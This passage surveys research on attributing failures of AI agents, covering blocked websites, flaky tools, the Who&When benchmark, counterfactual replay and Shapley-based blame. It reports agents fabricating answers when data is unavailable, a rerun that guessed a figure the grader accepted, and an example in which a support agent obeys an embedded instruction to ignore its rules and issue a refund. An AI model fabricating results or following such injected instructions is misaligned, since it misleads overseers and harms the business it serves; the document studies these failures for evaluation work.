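Researchers disagree about whether a website that blocks an agent counts as the agent's failure or as a broken task. Dong and colleagues count a CAPTCHA wall as a broken task, but *BrowserArena* (2025), which tests agents on live websites, lists trouble solving CAPTCHAs among the agents' own failures. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that some teams using the WebVoyager benchmark counted such blocks as failures, while others removed tasks without saying which, so their scores aren't comparable.

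*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* offers a more useful rule, which is to judge an agent by what it could control. Its process score doesn't penalise an agent for a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product, but does penalise it for giving up after one attempt. The same run can include both an obstacle the agent didn't cause and a poor response for which it is responsible. *SCOPE* (2025) reports more than 180 cases in which an agent used up its retries on a blocked site without trying an archived copy or another source.

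An agent that is blocked on one website isn't always allowed to use another. In a run from *ClawBench* (2026), an agent had to apply for an apartment on Zillow, a property website, but CAPTCHAs blocked every entrance to the site. It moved to another rental site, and the judge failed it partly for leaving Zillow. The instructions named Zillow, so the best the agent could have done was report that it was blocked.

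When a website blocks an agent, a reasonable test is whether any agent could have succeeded while following its instructions and the site's rules. If none could, the task was broken rather than difficult, even if a particular agent also behaved badly. The answer may depend on where the evaluators ran the tasks. *WebFovea* (2026) lists 16 sites in a set of 100 tasks that its researchers couldn't reach from their network, though other people might have reached them. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent may still want to count the blocks, because they affect how useful the whole system will be.

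Researchers who remove blocked tasks from a benchmark must avoid removing tasks just because their own agent failed them. *Back to Basics* (2026) cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 and another benchmark from 300 to 280, using rules based only on the website or the task's wording.

A flaky tool, which fails on some calls and works on others, is easier to classify because retrying often helps. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) creates such tools by rejecting calls at random, with a probability of up to 0.3. If a task needs ten successful calls and the tool rejects 30% of attempts, an agent that never retries will complete the task about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), while one that makes up to three attempts at each call will complete it about 76% of the time ((1 − 0.3³)¹⁰). Both agents face the same failure rate, so the gap comes from how they respond. If a real outage hit only one of two agents, the difference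 in their results might come entirely from when each one ran.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes tool failures that retrying can fix, those that require switching to another tool, and those that make the task impossible because no route remains. Even when the task is impossible, an agent can respond well or badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contrasts an agent that reports that the data is unavailable with one that makes up an answer. It traces fabrication to agents not noticing that data is faulty when they first accept it. A grader that checks only for the right answer fails both agents, and an auditor who then discards both runs because the task was broken loses the evidence that one agent was honest.

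### The wrong refund in an audit

The stale record in the refund example makes the task harder but doesn't break it, because a second query always exposes the error. If the second query could return the same stale record, no agent could detect the error on the runs where that happened, and the task would be broken on those runs.

An auditor using Dong and colleagues' verdicts would call the 7.2% of runs that end in a wrong refund genuine failures. If the benchmark is meant to measure only the support agent, the 9% of runs in which the approver blocks a refund the customer is owed are broken. Replacing the approver with one that passes every request would fix this. The support agent would then score 92%, and an agent that always re-queried would score 100%.

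An audit of the passes is harder because it depends on what the test is for. If only the final result matters, the agent earned every pass except those in the 0.8% of runs where the approver caught its mistake. But if the test is meant to measure whether the agent checks records before paying, it should get no credit for refunding immediately on a record that happened to be current. The agent passes in 83.8% of runs, and in 65.6% of runs it passes without checking, so 78% of its passes would be unearned.

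## Who&When: naming the responsible agent in a team

Once auditors have ruled out a broken task and a faulty grader, engineers who run a team of agents still need to know which agent to repair, a problem researchers call *failure attribution*. The 2025 benchmark Who&When made this problem measurable by having a model read the log of a failed run and name the agent responsible and the step where that agent made its decisive mistake.

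### The earliest decisive error

The benchmark covers teams in which one agent acts at a time. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, restate its definition for a run τ, where $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose someone replaces the action at step *i* of a failed run with a correct one and lets the run continue from there. If $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ is the new run, then in slightly simplified notation:

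$$\Delta_i(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad i^* = \min\{\,i : \Delta_i(\tau) = 1\,\}$$

A step is a *decisive error* if its Δ is 1, meaning that correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. A run can contain several decisive errors. Who&When attributes the failure only to the earliest, $i^*$, and to the agent that acted at that step.

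Who&When applies a but-for test only to the agents' steps. A database that returned an old record or a user who left out a fact can't be named responsible, even if correcting either would have saved the run. The rule also assigns shared fault to a single agent. Suppose a research agent finds a wrong figure and a checking agent accepts it. Correcting either step might have saved the run, but the research agent takes all the blame. If two mistakes would each have ruined the run by themselves (overdetermination), correcting only one doesn't save it, so neither is decisive.

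*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) instead describes the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. *AgentRx* (2026) also looks for the first unrecoverable failure, and notes that the step labelled in Who&When doesn't always fit the AgentRx definition. In the example of the wrong figure, the team could still recover until the checking agent accepted the figure, so by this definition the checking agent is to blame, not the research agent.

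### The labels and the first results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent, produced 58 of them. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

Expert annotators spent tens of hours reading the logs. They marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain and settled disagreements about those cases by discussion. The definition describes an experiment, but instead of rerunning the tasks, the annotators judged from the logs whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed.

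Who&When tested three ways of prompting a model: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step after another until it found an error, and repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

### Results in 2026

Models now do much better on the same data. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy for the automatically assembled teams. Liao and colleagues report the highest step accuracy for Magentic-One among methods tested on all its runs. No method in the table had access to the task's correct answer.

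| Method | Model | Assembled teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Magentic-One: step | Magentic-One: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15.9% | 59.5% | 5.2% | 48.3% |
| Whole log in one prompt (Bakish and colleagues) | Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Influence graph (Bakish and colleagues) | Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |
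| Error propagation (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 74.1% |

On the assembled teams, using a better model with the simplest method roughly tripled step accuracy, and using a better method with the old model improved it about as much.

Both of the newer methods try to separate an error from its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spend later steps trying to recover. Those failed attempts look worse than the click itself, so a model that judges each step in isolation tends to pick a step that is too late. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one, and use those estimates to shift suspicion back to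 earlier steps. They report step accuracy of 47.6% for the assembled teams and 34.5% for Magentic-One, but they tested on only half of the runs and used the rest to set up their method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table.

Bakish and colleagues have one agent turn the log into a graph, which links two actions if the later one inherited an error from the earlier one. Another agent follows the links backward from a suspicious action. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if the original log confirms that the later action's output contains the error described in the link. Liao and colleagues trace errors in a similar way, but also look for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress. They narrow the log to at most four candidates and ask a model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed.

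The layout of the log also affects accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the assembled teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, although the grouped log contained no new information. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. Some of earlier models' low scores may therefore reflect trouble reading a long transcript rather than trouble reasoning about causes.

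### Whether a failure has one right answer

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the labels are the main problem. They collected 289 runs using the same two kinds of team and hired three experts, who independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what was wrong with it and what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed about the steps in up to about 60% of cases.

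The experts often disagreed about what a good run would have looked like. For example, one expert might consider it a mistake for the agents to start by writing code instead of searching the web, while another might find it acceptable. The decisive-error formula doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it refers to a correct action without specifying which of several reasonable actions that is.

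In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, instead of choosing one label. They found that models sampled several times recovered many of the experts' answers, and concluded that models had seemed bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accepted only one answer. That conclusion is too strong, because Opus 5 with a plain prompt scores 46.4% on the assembled teams in Who&When, where the labels still accept only one answer and random guessing scores about 12%. The earlier models' weakness was therefore also real. In addition, matching any of several answers with several guesses is easier than matching one answer with one guess.

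Annotators agree more when they share a rule and can see everything the agents saw. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 220 failed runs. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This partly defends single labels, since a clear definition seems to remove some of the disagreement.

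Unlike Who&When, Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was explicitly responsible for catching an earlier agent's mistake and didn't, because until then the team could have recovered. Annotators could apply either rule consistently, but those using different rules could blame different agents for the same run. Agreement among annotators would therefore show that a rule is clear, but not that it is the right one for deciding what to repair.

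### What the logs leave out

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 runs. If an agent answers the wrong question, for example, a reader can't tell whether it misread its instructions or another agent passed on the wrong ones.

To measure the effect, they removed information from their own logs and had models attribute the failures. With only the agents' outputs, their main method named the right step in 17% of runs and the right agent in 54%. Restoring the inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 30% and 66%. This improved step accuracy proportionally more than agent accuracy, presumably because agents' roles reveal a good deal about who was at fault even in an incomplete log.

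A complete log can also show a fault that no agent label can describe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) searched the Who&When logs for signs of crashes. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The labels for these runs still name an agent, usually one other than the orchestrator. Such a label could be right if correcting that agent's mistake would have led to a correct answer before the crash. But under the definition, annotators cannot record that the crash ended the run or that the harness produced the answer.

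In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators excluded every run that failed only because a search tool kept timing out before they labelled the rest, reasoning that the cause was obvious and wasn't the agent's fault. This is sensible for testing whether models can find agents' mistakes, but it means engineers can't use the share of failures attributed to agents in such a dataset to estimate how often agents are to blame in practice.

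Wang and colleagues then had Claude read 88 of the Who&When runs in full and find where each error began. In 37 of them, Claude chose an earlier step than the labeled one. If correcting that earlier step would have made the run succeed, the labeled step is too late by the benchmark's own rule. But Claude may have been wrong, and nobody reran the tasks to check.

They also found that among 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Later agents therefore often missed a chance to save the run, and blaming only the earliest decisive error leaves out their part.

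### Always naming the last step

A model can score well on some benchmarks without reading the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a set of failed runs from τ-bench. For each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the target state. They defined the decisive step as the first change after which those actions could no longer produce it.

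Only 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif labelled these omissions by convention at the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. As a result, always choosing the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in the three sets dominated by omissions, and none of the methods they tested did better. On failures by Qwen2.5-7B, which more often made harmful changes, the same rule was right only 15% of the time.

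Judges also lost points because they applied a different definition of "decisive" from the one used for the labels. GPT-4o tended to pick an early root cause rather than the moment when the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the labeling convention to another judge, Mistral Small, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

The shortcut works much less well on Who&When, where annotators chose the labels without such a convention. Always naming the last step is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs, and always naming the first step is right in 16% of the runs by assembled teams. Even so, the best step accuracy on Magentic-One in the Who&When paper was about 9%, below the 12% from always naming the last step.

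Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best such rule. Bakish and colleagues' best result exceeds it by about 39 points on the assembled teams, and Liao and colleagues' best result exceeds it by about 21 on Magentic-One. Recent methods have therefore learned something from the logs, although part of it may be how these particular annotators assign blame.

### Creating errors instead of judging them

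People who defend labels can also use ones that don't depend on annotators' judgment. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 deliberately created failures. Its creators replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the run continue. The label is that step. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure.

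This provides evidence that each error made a difference, which answers the complaint that nobody tested the original labels. The error still may not deserve all the blame, because a later agent might have been able to catch it. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

Inserted errors can also be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. Judges trained on the labels, even very small models, scored 99.7–100%, 41 points more than GPT-4.1. They had learned to look for the place where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Adding relevant reasoning after that point lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on inserted errors, which made up for doing worse on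 natural ones.

Human labels therefore remain useful despite their faults. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes Who&When as small and limited in variety, but uses it because its annotators labelled real failures by hand. The datasets by In and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues now provide more such labels. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that such benchmarks all score a diagnosis against labels, whereas an engineer could rerun the task to see whether the suggested correction works.

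### The wrong refund

In the refund example, Who&When can't blame the order tool for its stale record because the tool isn't an agent. The support agent could have prevented the wrong refund by querying the tool again, and the other agent could have prevented it by blocking the refund, so both made decisive errors. Who&When assigns all the blame to the support agent because it acted first.

Under the structural causal model, the stale record, the support agent and the approver each had a degree of responsibility of 1. Who&When keeps only one of these causes, the agent that acted first. If the shop had the approver decide in advance whether to allow the next refund, the approver would act first and take all the blame, even though neither agent's behaviour would have changed.

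Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the approver is to blame instead if the approver's job includes catching refunds based on stale records, because the mistake was still recoverable until the approver passed the refund. Always naming the last step would give the right label under this rule but the wrong one under Who&When's. The experts hired by In and colleagues could mark both steps. If all three marked the hasty refund and one also marked the approval, the refund would rank first with 100% agreement and the approval second with 33%.

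Adding up labels over many runs can mislead an engineer about what to repair. All wrong refunds involve the same three events, so Who&When's rule labels the support agent responsible for each wrong refund. If the shop made the approver pass only 45% of refunds, the rate of wrong refunds would halve to 3.6%, but the support agent would still be labeled responsible for every wrong refund that remained. An engineer who looked only at the labels would have no reason to consider changing the approver.

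If the shop also counted refunds that the approver wrongly blocks as failures, the approver would be to blame for 56% of failures and the support agent for 44%. The support agent can't prevent a wrongly blocked refund, so the approver's decision is the only decisive error. Wrongly blocked refunds make up 9% of all runs, and wrong refunds make up 7.2%. The order tool would still be to blame for none, even though no wrong refund could happen without a stale record.

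## Replay experiments: rerunning a failed task from one step

An engineer can test whether a step mattered by restoring a failed run to the moment before that step, changing or resampling the step, and letting the agent continue. This method, called *counterfactual replay*, carries out the hypothetical experiment in the definition of a decisive error.

Many attribution methods still work from the log alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, call their final stage "counterfactual attribution", but in it a model reads the log and reasons about which errors came from earlier steps, without rerunning the task. Their method picks the same step as the annotators in 52% of Who&When's runs by assembled teams, but the annotators hadn't rerun the tasks either.

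### Why rerunning the whole task isn't enough

The simplest experiment is to run the whole task again with advice about what went wrong. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, show why a success doesn't prove that the advice helped. They collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and gave each method up to three new attempts. Restarting without advice repaired 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%.

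Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once when rerun three times, even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token.

One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the system never found the weather records. In a rerun without advice, the system still didn't find them, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted this.

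Luan and colleagues instead record every reply from the model and the tools. To replay a run, their software restarts the system and feeds it the recorded replies up to a chosen step, then lets the model and tools respond live. These replays reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for full reruns. The advantage grew to 25.7 percentage points when the software could reuse at least nine recorded steps.

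They then tried to repair each failed run once, by rerunning it from a step that showed a symptom, such as repetition or a broken constraint, with advice for that symptom. This repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a random step and 1.3% for the last step. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

### Causal Agent Replay

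A successful repair doesn't measure how much each step contributed to the failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) estimates each step's contribution by treating a run as a structural causal model. Its variables are the state the agent decides from at each step, the action it takes, the result the tool returns, and the final score.

In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and then sends the customer a polite message. The step that issued the refund only carried out the agent's earlier decision, though someone reading the log might blame that step.

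The software offers five interventions, each of which could apply to the wrong refund:

| Intervention at a step | In the wrong-refund example |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same policy | Let the support agent choose again |
| Force a particular action | Make it query the order tool again |
| Replace the tool's result | Return a current record |
| Edit the history | Add a warning that records can be out of date |
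| Change the model from that step on | Let another model finish the request |

After any of these, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. Its policy is random, so you can learn little from a single rerun. The software therefore continues the run many times and calculates how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

To attribute a failure, Shah gives the model exactly the same input it had at one step, with no correction or hint, and samples again. If the bad outcome then becomes much rarer, the failure depended on what the agent happened to do at that step or later.

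Redrawing one step also redraws all the random steps that follow it, so a change in the outcome may come from that step or a later one. Suppose an agent greets a customer and, two steps later, makes a bad decision that it makes on only 20% of runs. Redrawing the greeting gives the agent another chance at the decision, so the probability of the bad outcome falls from 100% to 20%. Redrawing the decision itself has the same effect, so the greeting looks as important as the decision even though it made no difference.

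Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. If the next step only carries out the bad decision, redrawing that step changes nothing, so the rule correctly picks the decision. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run whose middle step determined the outcome. The rule picked that step, and redrawing the last one had no significant effect.

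A rule that picks one step can't describe a failure that needed two. In Shah's second test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The reported totals imply that each goes wrong on 30% of redraws. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing everything lowers the chance by only 0.91.

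Shapley values avoid this double counting. For any set of steps *S*, let

$$v(S) = P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{the steps in } S \text{ keep their original actions})$$

with every other step redrawn. Start with all the steps redrawn, then put the original actions back one at a time, noting how much each one raises the chance of a bad outcome. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all *n*! orders of the *n* steps:

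$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i) \big]$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of steps put back before step *i*. In the two-step test, putting a step back first raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30, and putting it back second raises it from 0.30 to 1. Each step gets 0.455, the average of these two increases (0.21 and 0.70). Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. Before rounding, its estimates added up to 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91.

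Even a ten-step run has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software samples orders at random within a fixed budget and pairs each with its reverse. It also reruns a combination of steps whenever it comes up again. Reusing the earlier result would take less compute but make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow.

In these tests, the calculation recovers known answers in two small artificial models, but that doesn't show how well it works on a real agent, where redrawn steps may lead to tool calls and conversations that weren't in the original run.

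### Subtracting what the agent would have done anyway

*ReplayRCA*, published in October 2026, uses replay to score models' diagnoses of an agent's failures. The agent, called the worker, handles refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. When it fails, a second model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software rebuilds the state before that step by rerunning all the earlier actions, and checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte. It then executes the replacement, and the same worker continues without further help.

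The diagnosing model can't pass the worker a plan, because the software deletes explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text. The score therefore depends on whether one action at the right step is enough for the rerun to succeed.

Some continuations would succeed without any correction. To subtract them, *ReplayRCA* runs a *placebo* that restores the same step, executes the worker's original action and lets the worker continue. There are five continuations of each kind, and the score is:

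$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

$Y_j$ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, $a_t$ is the original action at the chosen step *t*, and $a'$ is its replacement.

One worker failed because its email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Grok 4.7 replaced the email the worker had sent at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded. Only one of five succeeded when the software replayed the original email as a placebo, so the repair scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so its score was −60. Without the placebo, this correction would have seemed useless rather than harmful.

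The benchmark contains 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. The researchers kept a failure only if the worker failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and replaying its own first irreversible action succeeded at most 20% of the time. Even so, replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Judging diagnoses by raw success rates would have credited them with much of this recovery, which occurred without any correction.

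Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair of 13 models, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40–63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The order also depends on settings, since the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort and raising it improved Haiku's score by 15.2 points. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may combine several mistakes that one action can't fix.

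Always choosing the last step works well on some labelled benchmarks but poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last. In a separate track, models supervised runs live and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs in this track were 14.5 points less effective than its later diagnoses of the same failures.

A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause, because different repairs can fix the same run. Suppose a worker skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could correcting the amount. *ReplayRCA* accepts either repair, while Who&When accepts only the earlier one. The two may be equally good for rescuing a single run, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure would learn more from the skipped policy.

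Agreement among models about the step is also a poor predictor of whether a repair works. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the step that other models favoured in 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth by repair. These results all come from one simulated shop, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Whether a replay matches the original run

Replay is informative only if the restored run resembles the original in every way that matters. One source of difference is the model. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0. The main reason, according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes from it, is that a server's load keeps changing, which changes how many requests it processes together.

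People who run their own models can make their results repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this and lets each request carry a seed, which fixes its random choices. The average slowdown was about 34%. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a very small test of hosted and self-served models. A hosted model given the same text and seed reproduced its output in none of four calls, while a self-served model did so in all 34.

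A replay can use the model's recorded replies up to the intervention, so this variation matters mostly afterwards. Because of it, an engineer can't keep the noise fixed, which a structural causal model requires for working out what would have happened in this particular run. Comparing many continuations, as Shah does, still shows how an intervention changes the chance of failure.

The environment can also contain randomness that a saved copy doesn't capture. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of AgentCE-Bench, whose tools reject some calls at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined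 which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

The replay would have looked perfect to an engineer who compared the copies only with one another. Comparing final grades would also have missed the problem, because the test program retried its calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure how often a restored run agrees with the original before drawing conclusions from it. They note that Shah's software can report how often replayed actions match, but that Shah gives no figure.

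Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured such agreement in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Their November study reran the recorded code from all 71 failures in an archive of GPT-4o runs, without calling a model. They replayed each run twice with its ordinary settings and twice with the random-number generator reset before every interaction, for 284 replays in total. A run counted as matching only if both repetitions matched.

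| What had to match | Ordinary replay | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest comparison, resetting the generator added 26 matching runs. It added only four when printed output didn't have to match, because most of the mismatches involved login token expiry. Engineers still can't ignore differences in printed text, since a live agent would read the text and might act differently. One run didn't finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

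The four remaining runs had real differences in the phone app's database, although the test results were the same. A run could also pass the strictest comparison despite a difference. In one such run, the original program logged in 20 times and received the same token each time. Resetting the generator reproduced this, but ordinary replay produced 20 different tokens. The output still matched because the program had printed only the first token.

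Liu and Lu then added code that logged out and tried to reuse the first token to change a playlist. The attempt succeeded after the ordinary replay, because logging out had cancelled a different token, but failed after the other replay. An engineer testing a correction from that point could mistake a login problem for an effect of the correction. Liu and Lu did not measure how often hidden differences change a diagnosis.

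When an agent clicks through a screen, interface timing can also put replayed actions out of step with the recording. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which notes this problem, allowed up to three attempts to restore each state.

Some actions can't be replayed safely. An engineer can restore a shop's database but can't unsend an email, and five continuations on a live payment system might send five refunds. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and ReplayRCA's shop is entirely simulated. However, a simulated tool must be able to answer calls that the original run never made. The log of the wrong refund contains no reply to a second query, so the engineer would have to build an order tool that could return the correct record. Live tools avoid that work but may respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the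 original run.

### The wrong refund

Shah redraws only an agent's actions. If we redraw the actions of the support agent and the approver but leave the record stale, a wrong refund still goes out in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of continuations. Redrawing prevents it in the other 28%, which splits into Shapley shares of 19 percentage points for the support agent and 9 for the approver. The stale record gets no share because it is never redrawn.

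To include the record, we can also redraw the order tool's output, with a 10% chance of a stale record. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* sets a precedent by assigning scores to states of the environment as well as to agents. In its example, a simulated patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if a clinician had overridden an AI assistant at one step. Of the override's effect, 54.4% came through changes in the patient's condition, and the rest came through later decisions by the clinician and the AI.

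With all three parts of the refund redrawn, the chance of a wrong refund is 0.072. Putting the original events back raises it to 1, but the size of each increase depends on the order:

| Order of putting events back | Stale record | Support agent | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, agent, approver | 0.648 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Record, approver, agent | 0.648 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| Agent, record, approver | 0.810 | 0.018 | 0.100 |
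| Agent, approver, record | 0.900 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Approver, record, agent | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.008 |
| Approver, agent, record | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| **Average (Shapley share)** | **0.771** | **0.106** | **0.051** |

The shares sum to 0.928. The first row follows the order of events and gives the same result as Pan and Schölkopf's division into skill and luck, with values based on the true state. The record has the largest average because it was the most unusual part of the run. A redraw replaces the stale record with a current one 90% of the time, but changes the support agent's choice only 20% of the time and the approver's only 10%.

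The point-of-commitment rule can assign blame to different agents depending on the number of reruns. Redrawing the approver's decision prevents the wrong refund 10% of the time, so 20 reruns would typically produce two good outcomes, too few for a 95% bootstrap interval to exclude zero. The blame would then fall on the support agent, whose redraw prevents the wrong refund 28% of the time. With 100 reruns, the interval for the approver would normally exclude zero, and the blame would fall on the approver.

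ReplayRCA's method substitutes a better action instead of redrawing the old one. If the support agent re-queries, no continuation ends in a wrong refund. In the placebo, the agent repeats its immediate refund and the approver blocks it 10% of the time, so re-querying lowers the rate of wrong refunds by 90 percentage points. Making the approver block the refund lowers the rate by 100 points, because repeating the approver's original decision to pass the refund always leads to a wrong refund.

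These scores don't depend on how often the support agent refunds at once, but its Shapley share does. If *p* is the probability that it skips the check and refunds at once, its share is 0.53 × (1 − *p*), so the method assigns less of the failure to an agent that skips the check more often. An agent that skips it on half of its runs gets 0.265, and one that skips it on 80% gets 0.106. An agent that always skips it gets zero, as in the division into skill and luck, because redrawing its step changes nothing.

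Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) give the theory behind such redraws in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. When a train runs late because it waited for another delayed train, they count only the delay it adds itself, so a variable that just copies its input contributes nothing. An agent that always pays when the record makes a refund look due is such a copy. Janzing and colleagues measure contributions to variation. They observe that a large expected delay is a flaw in the schedule, while large variation points to a problem in running the train. By the same reasoning, an agent that never checks has a flaw in its policy, and redrawing from that policy can't reveal that flaw.

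They also describe three authors who each add a section to a document. If the last author finds an error in the first section, they may blame the first author for writing it and the second for not correcting it. Redrawing each author's section from what that author usually writes captures what each one added. To account for the second author's failure to correct the error, an investigator has to compare that author with someone who would have corrected it.

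We can make that comparison within the Shapley calculation by replacing the support agent's action with a second query instead of redrawing it:

| Baseline | Stale record | Support agent | Approver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits, with the agent refunding at once on 80% of runs | 0.771 | 0.106 | 0.051 | 0.928 |
| Habits, with the agent always refunding at once | 0.855 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.910 |
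| Agent should always re-query; others keep their habits | 0.435 | 0.530 | 0.035 | 1.000 |
| Correct record, second query and blocked refund | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

In the third row, the support agent's share is 0.53 whether it normally skips the check on 80% of runs or all of them. If we hold the stale record and the approver's decision fixed as well, substituting the second query removes the whole failure, so the support agent is fully to blame by that test. In the fourth row, correcting any one of the three parts prevents the wrong refund, so the shares are equal.

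Comparing the failed step with what the agent usually does helps an engineer find out what was unusual about the run, for example when wrong refunds have suddenly become more common. Comparing it with what the agent should have done is better for judging whether the agent behaved acceptably, but someone has to set that standard. Requiring the agent to query again is easy to defend here, but checking every record might be unreasonable if each query cost money or delayed the customer.

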